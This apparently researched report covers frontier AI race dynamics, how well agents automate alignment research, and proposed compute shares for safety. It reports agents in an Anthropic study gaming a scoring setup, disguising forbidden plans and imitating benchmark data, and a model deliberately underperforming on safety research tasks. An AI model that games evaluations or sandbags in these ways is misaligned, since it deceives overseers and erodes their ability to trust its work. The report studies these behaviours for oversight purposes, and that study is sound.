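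Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between AI labs using illustrative numbers. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research, while a constant 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's potential gains.

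A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. In a race among *N* labs, the least it must remove is

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule for all the labs, it is only 0.25%.

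The last column of this table follows from the 5% that always goes to safety.

| Scenario | Capability research, share of all compute | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe | Safety's share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% | 9% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 | 53% | 31% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% | 94% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% | 99% |

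These sizes deserve little trust, because Gan took the 75% from a hypothetical scenario and set the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would choose 50%. The labs in the model also earn nothing from customers during the race, so they lose far less by waiting than a real company would. The direction of the effect is more believable, and it agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

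Gan also calculates how much of a safety gain the labs lose by racing faster. If each month of safety research produces 25% more knowledge and the labs keep their old speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs then raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, which brings the chance back up to 66%. For the larger gains Gan tried, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the benefit.

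A different model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives some reason for optimism. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances steadily on its own. A firm that gets ahead of that knowledge exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

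In this model, faster safety progress favours restraint, because a firm loses less by pausing when safety catches up sooner. But firms may still race even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as they can. Restraint is harder when firms can't see each other's progress, since one can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about information, because the teams in their model chose only once, whereas these firms can react to each other over time.

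*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can push firms to release prematurely to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also lead them to wait and learn from a rival's experience.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence about how people behave in such races. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to the opponent's choice in the previous round, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The participants had much less at stake than a company's board does, but the result suggests that companies trying to catch up are worth watching as well as the leader.

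### Do AI companies fit the assumptions?

Safety work slows development somewhat, as OpenAI's monitoring costs and pauses in training show. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that the argument for a race to the bottom would hold even if safety work contributed to speed, as long as it contributed less than other uses of the same money.

Competition should encourage safety research that also helps labs improve or release their products. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers makes them more reliable, and *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that this training may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models. Competition is most likely to reduce research that no product needs soon, such as tests for whether a future model would deceive its developers.

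It's less certain that the first company to finish would take most of the reward. Companies act as though leads matter. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from planned products to respond. But OpenAI's loss of the lead is also evidence that early advantages don't always last. RAND, a research organization, warns against overreacting to temporary leads, though its analysis concerns competition between two economies.

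Gan's results depend heavily on how sensitive the contest between labs is to timing. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Halving that sensitivity cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 8% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

The third assumption is that the market doesn't reward safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) supports it by quoting a former president of Ford, who was fond of saying "Safety doesn't sell." It also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who announced at the launch of an AI search engine in 2023 that "a race starts today." These quotations show what executives believed, or wanted competitors to believe, but not what customers bought.

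The usual reply is that safe products sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In their model, *θ* is low or even negative in this case, so better performance and greater safety go together. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts has a similar reason to prefer a reliable agent.

Both sides could be right about different kinds of safety. A customer can notice an agent that deletes files and switch to another supplier. The same customer has little reason to pay extra for computer security that protects strangers, or to prevent a worldwide catastrophe that a rival developer could cause anyway. We therefore expect competition to protect work on reliability and security better than research on preventing loss of control of AI. A company's total hardening share could hide this difference.

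Staff could also reward safety by refusing to work for careless companies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists talent among the resources that a winner can capture, so researchers may be drawn more to companies that are winning the race than to cautious ones. A better test would be which job offers safety-minded researchers accept when companies differ in both pay and safety record.

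### Will AI labour follow the staff?

Several AI companies plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research on their successors. Critics reply that these companies already employ many human researchers and assign only a small minority of them to alignment. They ask why, if it would make sense to use most human-level AI for alignment, the companies don't use most of their staff that way now. A company that says it has to keep up with its rivals today will probably have a rival a few months behind when human-level AI arrives, and can give the same excuse then. On this view, AI agents will mostly do capability research because that is what most researchers do now.

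The main answer is that the incentives will change. Today's models may be far from dangerous enough to justify assigning most staff to alignment, while human-level AI would be close to that point. The critics respond that a company that plans to put safety first later should show it by doing more now. Doing more now would be better evidence than a promise, but a company could sincerely think that safety research will be more useful once it has better models to study.

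The safety share may not have to change, because a constant share of a rapidly growing AI workforce could still do a lot of alignment research. A chip shortage might also slow capability research more than alignment research, although that would affect how fast each advances rather than which one a company chooses.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the risk is low but stop when it is high enough, which supports the idea that incentives change with danger. OpenAI's pauses in training are a small real example. But the firms in the model agree about the danger and can see each other's progress. A company that underestimates the risk, or suspects a rival of hiding a lead, might keep its agents on capability research well past the point where both it and its rival would prefer to stop. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms in a crowded industry keep racing even when they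 all understand that the prize is no longer worth having.

The critics' forecast is therefore most convincing for an industry with many close competitors and no common rule, and weaker for a company with a long lead. Jensen and colleagues find that a player with a large enough cost advantage can become very safe, because its rivals can barely compete and it no longer needs to put everything into performance. A small advantage can instead make the race more dangerous. If one company's internal agents gave it such an advantage, their effect on its safety share would depend on how large the advantage was.

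## How much alignment work can AI labour do?

Devoting a constant share of a growing AI workforce to alignment research helps only if agents can do that research. They can already do a good deal of it for a few dollars an hour when there is a score to improve. There is much less evidence that they can do the parts nobody knows how to score.

### Three kinds of alignment work

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), an essay from the research organization Forethought, divides automated alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work on particular models.

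Empirical research means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. An agent might compare twenty training methods to see which one makes a model lie least. This takes almost the same skills as capability research, so Cotton-Barratt expects AI companies to automate it without any special effort.

Conceptual research works out what to aim for and how to measure it. For example, someone has to define lying before agents can count a model's lies. Cotton-Barratt includes benchmark design in this category, although today the same people often design the benchmark and run the experiments. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable sign of progress to train agents on. Ways to help automate it include collecting examples of good reasoning for training, building software that gets more conceptual progress out of existing models, and developing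 tests of conceptual skill.

Direct work makes a particular model safer. Agents might search a new model's training data for examples that reward deceit, or monitor the model while it trains. Companies would need systems for assigning these jobs to agents, and data that improves the agents' judgement. In the most ambitious version, a model would reflect on its own training and steer itself towards better behaviour. That would be risky because it works only if the model is already honest and cares about being aligned.

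Choosing good things to measure matters more as experiments get easier to run, and running more experiments won't make that choice. A company that gives 5% of its AI labour to alignment could still use all of that share on experiments, since agents do those best.

### What agents did when they had a score

The best evidence on empirical research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, one failure at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

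Four agents began each run by surveying the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper and submit the code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read each other's results and reuse each other's code. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and the scoring program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

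The score for each benchmark was

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

If a model answers honestly 40% of the time and training raises that to 85%, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of this figure across three to five benchmarks, so a weak result on one benchmark lowers the score sharply. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives 43%, where an ordinary average would give 63%.

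According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in automated audits, where another model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Methods that agents tuned on a single benchmark did not generalize, so success depended on researchers having already built several good benchmarks for each failure.

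For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Anthropic's most striking numbers, that agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%, compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. The agents' advantage on deception over the best human proposal was only about 20%. Chen and colleagues see the comparison not as a direct contest but as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search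 for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

The cost difference is harder to dispute. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn in an eight-hour day. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips used to train the models.

Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which agents started from a researcher's proposal with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. But all the agents had read the human literature, and they relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique. In a single trial without the literature review, the agents closed about 21% of the gap instead of 29%. Agents might do less well on a failure that nobody has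 written about.

A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. In others, it disguised a forbidden plan or built training data that imitated the benchmark. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might have succeeded.

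It's less clear that these methods work on the models companies release. In the earlier Anthropic experiment that used $18,000 of compute, the agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, while human researchers recovered 23% (Jengar, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*). But The Decoder reported that the effect vanished when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production models.

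Chen and colleagues had more success with a large model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, while the released version scored 72%. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive much more training on other tasks.

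### Work that is hard to score

Researchers already knew how to measure all ten of those failures. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people can evaluate some kinds of alignment research much better than others, and he sorts the research into three groups on that basis.

Work in the easiest group can be evaluated by checking whether a number goes up. Most science needs more judgement, for example about whether an experiment was well designed or what its result means, but further experiments and mathematical checks settle many disputes. Carlsmith calls the hardest group conceptual research, where people can only think about an argument and debate it. Disagreements in philosophy and politics can last for centuries, which suggests that people are not very good at this.

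Capability research has an unusual number of scores to improve, but Carlsmith notes that it also needs ordinary scientific judgement, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Agents can cheat on coding tests or flatter a researcher's bad plan in capability research as well as in alignment research, so AI companies have commercial reasons to solve these problems. Much alignment research is also ordinary science. Carlsmith worries most about the conceptual part, which includes working out how a future model could become dangerous and judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe.

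Mistakes in alignment research can also be more dangerous to discover. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of training an AI to make money. A company can start it with a virtual account, then move to a real one. If the AI trades badly, the company loses some money and tries again. But releasing an AI far more capable than people is not a safe way to find out whether it is aligned. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the stronger one.

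*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing but false assurance of safety even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three will pass it one time in 1,000. If all three depend on the same mistaken assumption, they will pass it one time in ten. A company that thought the tests were independent would underestimate this risk by a factor of 100, and having more agents run more tests of the same kind would increase its confidence without reducing the risk.

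Human researchers can also share a mistaken assumption, but in most sciences later results eventually expose it. Bowkis and colleagues think that in alignment research, a company could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. They also expect the work to become harder to check as models improve, because agents will design more complicated experiments and models will have more ways to misbehave.

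Carlsmith is more optimistic. He argues that agents would be a great help even if they only matched the best human researchers, and that reaching that level may not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Large numbers of automated experiments could then improve the tools for checking conceptual work, such as methods for reading a model's internal workings. That seems plausible, but these tools are easiest to test on questions with known answers, and conceptual research has few of those.

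There is little direct evidence on how agents handle work that is hard to score. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents creating benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with the finding that human ideas didn't help Anthropic's agents, because those agents started with benchmarks, for which people had already done much of the conceptual work.

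*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from only two case studies that agents could not do open-ended AI research on their own as of July 2026. Newer agents may do better. The study covers AI research in general, so the same weakness could also limit capability research.

An agent may also be able to do safety research but not do it properly. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI caught its GPT-6 Astra model deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. A company that measured its safety share in computing hours would count this work in full.

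### More benchmarks for capability than for safety

Developers can more easily train agents for a type of research if they have a benchmark for it, and capability research has many more public benchmarks than safety research. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can take responsibility for AI development from end to end. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) tests agents that improve themselves, and cites two other benchmarks from July and August 2026, one on algorithm design and one on training data research.

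frmsaul lists two benchmarks for safety research, SAEScientist-Bench and AuditBench, which covers techniques for auditing a model's alignment, but finds no large or comprehensive one. A bigger benchmark would show researchers which tasks they can delegate to AI and could reveal when a model is holding back. It would also give AI companies a public ranking to compete on. Some safety discoveries also make models more capable, but frmsaul expects them to add little because so much money already goes into capability research.

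The shortage is probably smaller than the public lists suggest, since AI companies also build and buy safety research tasks for internal use. If Cotton-Barratt is right that empirical alignment research needs the same skills as capability research, agents trained on capability benchmarks will improve at it anyway. The shortage therefore matters most for conceptual work, where benchmarks are also hardest to build.

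### Is a fixed share enough?

The case for a fixed safety share is that a small share of a much larger workforce can still do a lot of alignment research. If AI makes a company's research workforce 20 times as large, 5% of the new workforce equals the whole old one, so the company could keep its safety share at 5% and do as much alignment research each year as if all its current researchers had switched to alignment.

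But the other 95% of research labour grows just as fast. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 5 of them on alignment, and its next generation of models needs 190 researcher-years of capability work. The 95 capability researchers finish in two years, and in that time the alignment researchers do 10 researcher-years of work. With 20 times as much labour in both areas, the company finishes the next generation in about five weeks, and the alignment team still does only 10 researcher-years of work in that time.

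If *s* is the share of labour that goes to alignment, then

alignment work per generation = capability work per generation × *s*/(1 − *s*).

The size of the workforce cancels out. To double the alignment work done for each generation, this company would have to raise the share from 5% to about 9.5%.

A fixed share is therefore enough only if today's amount of alignment work per generation is enough and will stay enough as models become more capable. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it will stay enough. A larger workforce helps much more if something else slows capability progress. If the company in the example paused capability work for a year, its enlarged alignment team would do 100 researcher-years of work, compared with 5 for the original team. This is one reason Carlsmith thinks restraint on capabilities remains extremely important even if companies automate alignment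 research.

Some research also takes time no matter how many agents there are. Chen and colleagues point out that the more serious failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days. With five agents in parallel, 150 half-hour training runs take about 15 hours. If each attempt took three days, the same search would take 90 days, much longer than the five weeks between generations in the example. The company could run more attempts at once if it had the chips, but agents would learn less from one attempt before starting the next.

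The best argument for a fixed share is that a chip shortage might slow capability research more than alignment research. In Tadepalli's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, multiplying labour by 20 while the supply of chips stays fixed makes capability research 5.2 times as fast. If alignment research depended much less on chips, with exponents of 0.9 and 0.1, the same increase in labour would make it 14.8 times as fast.

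The table applies these numbers to a company that keeps its safety share constant. The last two rows also use Amdahl's law, on the assumption that people still have to do 30% of the work at the old pace.

| Assumption | Speed of capability research | Speed of alignment research | Alignment progress per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only labour matters | 20× | 20× | 1× |
| Chips are fixed | 5.2× | 14.8× | 2.9× |
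| Chips are fixed, and people must do 30% of alignment research | 5.2× | 2.9× | 0.55× |
| Chips are fixed, and people must do 30% of both | 2.3× | 2.9× | 1.25× |

Nobody has measured the exponents for alignment research, but Anthropic's study suggests that some of it needs few chips. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes only 75 chip-hours. Other alignment research could need far more. Carlsmith notes that if the first, very expensive stage of training made models deceptive, researchers might have to repeat that stage many times to find out how to prevent the deception.

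Low use of compute may also mean researchers lack good ways to use more. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* asks which safety method could turn a billion dollars of compute into a predictable increase in safety. One candidate is training monitors against models that keep looking for ways to evade them. If methods like this work well, safety research could use many more chips, and a company that gave it 5% of its labour but very little compute would miss much of the benefit.

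In the third row of the table, even unlimited AI labour could make alignment research only 3.3 times as fast, so it would fall behind capability research whatever share of the agents it received. The company would have to move more people into the alignment work that agents can't do, or slow its capability research. In the last row, capability research has the same limit, and alignment progress per generation is slightly higher than today. Whether a fixed share of AI labour is enough may therefore depend mostly on which kind of research has more work that only people can do.

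## What commitments to a safety share have been made or proposed?

In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to safety research, but the team meant to use it broke up within a year. Researchers have since proposed shares ranging from a quarter of a company's compute to a third of its research budget. No government appears to require any of them.

### OpenAI's 20%

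In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to align AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Gan cites the pledge as a forerunner of the current proposals.

The words "to date" make a large difference, because AI companies keep adding chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips when it makes such a pledge and reserves 20,000 for safety. If its total doubles every year, the reserved chips provide 20% of its compute in the first year, 2.5% in the fourth, and about 5% over the four years. Some readers in 2023 instead took the pledge to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI expected to have over the four years.

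OpenAI seems not to have provided the compute, even on the narrow reading. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever also left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

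The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still spend the promised amount on alignment. But the public wording set no amount for any particular year, so the company could put off the spending without clearly breaking its word. The 20% that Constantin reported in August 2026 is a separate figure for the extra compute OpenAI needs to monitor risky work.

### Proposals from outside the companies

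In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. We can't compare this directly with OpenAI's pledge, because budgets cover salaries as well as chips. A third of research compute would be more than five times the 6% that Anthropic measured in July 2026.

The proposals of 2026 mostly concern pacing, which means deliberately delaying the date at which companies develop AI of a given capability. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for pacing. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published the first detailed set of shares. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for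 US regulation:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for external inference (serving customers).
2. Two minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for external inference and 25% for safety research that the company publishes.
3. A limit on which models a company may use to automate AI research, such as only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
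4. A ceiling on risk, for example less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, with outside assessors judging whether each company stays under it.

Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with the simplest option and moving to the harder ones, though they would use only one of options 2 and 3. Option 2 requires at least 70% of compute to go to customers and at least 25% to safety, which leaves at most 5% for capability research and everything else. The limit on capability research comes mostly from the customer minimum. With only the safety minimum, a company could put the other 75% into capability research.

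The government would also measure models' capabilities and adjust the minimums if AI advanced faster than it wanted. The numbers are only examples. Lifland and colleagues spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals, which they call tentative.

By November, members of the same group had proposed a simpler rule, that companies reduce the compute they use for capability research. The main example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) is a 15% cap from January 2027. Capability research here includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer.

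In one hypothetical example, a company cuts capability work from 66% of its compute to 20%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for classifiers that screen for misuse rises from 4% to 11%. Research that doesn't advance capability also gains about 7 percentage points. That research gets about 15% of the freed compute, and most of the rest goes to serving customers.

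Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, but they would use the time to establish a more durable policy, such as an international agreement.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a LessWrong post, proposes a share that depends on capability. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The post puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. Companies would have to give safety 25% of their compute by the time models reach 205, and more after that.

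The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd finds that safety often takes 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. The score seems to come from comparing disasters. The worst nuclear accident did about $700 billion of damage, and ptd estimates that the most damaging AI attack so far did $3–6 billion. If danger doubles every five points, as ptd assumes, the 36 points from 169 to 205 are about seven doublings, which would turn $3–6 billion into roughly $440–880 billion.

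ptd concedes that this is heavily simplified. It is also unclear why the cost of building a safe reactor should tell us how many chips alignment research needs. The main argument for the number is political. ptd thinks that companies might really accept 25%, and that a commitment with a definite condition would set a precedent for stricter ones, although it is "obviously, not enough" by itself.

### Calls without a number

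In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used that time to advance alignment. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weaker models of the time, but that current models are far more useful to study.

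Extra time helps safety research only if somebody uses it for that work, so organizations still have to decide on a safety share if there is a delay. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks, which is too vague to hold the company to. Anthropic expects that its published compute figures would shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

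Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Anthropic also adopted a small speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legal limit of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

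In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. If a runaway process took six more generations of models, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the six waits would total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, but even that overstates the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. A company can also use its chips however it likes during a waiting period, so the wait adds nothing to the safety share unless the company chooses to move some of them to safety work.

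Ajeya Cotra has argued that once AI can do most AI research, companies should redirect much of that labour from making AI more capable to protective work, such as alignment research and defence against attacks. The proposal suits a company whose agents can switch jobs overnight, but it doesn't specify how much labour to move or when.

Some safety researchers would rather have charitable funders pay for automated safety work directly, with grants that let a promising project spend $100 million or more on compute. Gan puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $61 million a day, so $100 million would cover less than two days of it. Such grants could support work that no company wants to do, but they can't replace a share of a company's own compute. Independent groups also lack access to the strongest internal models.

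Governments have not set a safety share either. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Internal teams, independent auditors and a committee of each company's board are to check that the controls work. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research and doesn't specify who should give it up. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but sets no minimum for safety work.

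The table lists the main proposals with the resource that each one divides.

| Source | Rule | Resource |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% for alignment over four years | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| Bengio and others, 2024 | At least a third for safety and ethical use | Research and development budget |
| Lifland and colleagues | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | All compute |
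| Larsen and Dean | At most 15% for capability research | All compute |
| ptd | 25% for safety once models reach 205 on the index | Compute |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 14-day wait before a new model does capability research | Time |

### A model of who should pay, and when

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives the most detailed model of where a company should find extra compute for safety. The model has one AI company and a regulator that wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible without costing customers too much.

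The company starts with the same split as in the earlier example, with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. At full speed, it would go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts in 18 months. The company's compute doubles every six months. Capability research again advances with the square root of the compute it receives, and also speeds up as the models doing the research improve.

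The speed at which safety research builds up protective knowledge, relative to its speed at the starting share, is

learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%).

The first half represents what the company learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. At the starting share, each month of learning cuts all later danger by about 8%. Raising the share to 14.8% triples safety compute but makes learning only 1.36 times as fast, so each month cuts later danger by about 11%. After 18 months at the higher share, danger is 12% of what it would have been with no learning, compared with 21% at the starting share.

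The danger has two parts. One grows with the time spent at each level of capability, because a model in use has repeated chances to cause harm. The other comes from each step up in capability, however quickly the company takes it. Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before the more dangerous steps, but it also prolongs exposure to the first kind of danger.

Gan measures how much a larger safety share reduces the value of the company's services to customers. That value rises with the square root of the compute behind the services, so the first chips taken from customers reduce it the least. In the main example, customers may lose up to 11.5% of the value over the 18 months, which allows the company to cut their share of compute from 45% to 35.2% and raise safety's share to 14.8%.

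The next table compares four policies. The first, full speed, takes nothing from customers, while the other three each use all of the 11.5%. All four keep capability research at 50% of compute, so none of them delays a model.

| Policy | Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant larger share | 14.8% | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
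| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

Spending on safety early helps because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come, and because customers lose less when the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. "Early" here refers to capability, which grows slowly at first. In the two-stage policy, the safety share drops when the company is 30% of the way to the final capability level, which takes about 12 of the 18 months by Gan's formula.

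The extra safety compute could also come from capability research. Each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the 18 months by about three days, which leaves more time for safety knowledge to grow. At the constant 14.8% share, another unit of safety compute removes 25% more danger if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will free up.

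How much that wait costs depends on how many of those chips can serve customers afterwards. If customers can eventually use 95% of the company's compute, finishing late is expensive, and they do better to give up some compute now. If they can never use more than their original 45%, they lose less by waiting, and capability research should give up some compute too. The two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5%. (The figure of about 64% given earlier is a research share, and the two only happen to be close.)

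In the main example, when compute is diverted to safety matters more than whether it comes only from customers or also from capability research. Replacing a constant share with a twelve-stage policy lowers the chance of catastrophe by 6.7 percentage points. Letting that policy cut capability research as well lowers it by less than one more point, even in the case that favours such cuts. If the sacrifice is three times as large, allowing those cuts lowers the chance by between 2 and 8 points, because customers have already given up the compute they miss least.

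### How far to trust the model

These probabilities follow from assumed risks. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that chance to 40%. If the assumed chance at full speed is 25% instead, and the pause would reduce it to 10%, the twelve-stage policy lowers it to 14%. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the danger added up over the whole period, and the policy cuts *H* by the same proportion in both cases, almost half.

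The model can be used to work out consistently what follows from a given estimate of the danger, but not to determine whether the real danger is 75%, 25% or 5%. The cut of almost half depends on safety research being productive, which Gan inferred from one judgement about a pause and didn't measure.

The conclusion about whose compute should go to safety is more sensitive to how the value of services rises with compute. If value rises slightly faster than the square root of compute, the threshold drops from 63.5% to 43%, and customers should give up compute even if they can never use more than their original share. If it rises more slowly, the threshold passes 100%, and capability research should always contribute. Gan notes that short-run estimates of demand for AI tokens suggest the second case, though demand could respond more strongly over a longer period.

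The model also has no rivals that make decisions. A 12-month limit on any delay represents a competitor that might catch up, and the company does whatever the regulator orders.

### Floors, caps and triggers

A floor is a minimum for safety research, a cap is a maximum for capability research, and a trigger is a condition that puts either into effect. The next table applies a 25% floor and a 15% cap to a hypothetical company. Its last row uses the two minimums from August.

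| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers and other uses | Safety compute per unit of capability compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 6% | 34% | 0.1 |
| Floor, with customers paying | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.42 |
| Cap, with customers gaining | 15% | 6% | 79% | 0.40 |
| Floor and cap | 15% | 25% | 60% | 1.7 |
| August minimums | 5% | 25% | 70% | 5 |

The floor and the cap give almost the same ratio of safety compute to capability compute. The floor quadruples safety research without changing the pace of AI development. The cap leaves safety research at 6% but slows capability research, which gives the safety team longer to work on each generation of models. The cap helps more if some safety work takes months however many chips it has, while the floor helps more if the safety team already has more ideas than it has chips to test them.

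As a company's compute grows, a floor set as a fixed amount, like OpenAI's, becomes a smaller share of the total, while a cap set as a share allows more compute in absolute terms. If compute doubles every six months, a company that cuts capability research from 66% to 15% of its compute will, after 13 months, use as much for that research as it did before the cut.

This is one reason a severe cap causes only a limited delay. The table below uses Gan's formula for the pace of research and assumes that the period lasts 18 months at full speed and that 66% of compute is in capability research at the start.

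| Share left for capability research | Delay |
|---|---|
| 33% | 4 months |
| 15% | 9 months |
| 5% | 17 months |

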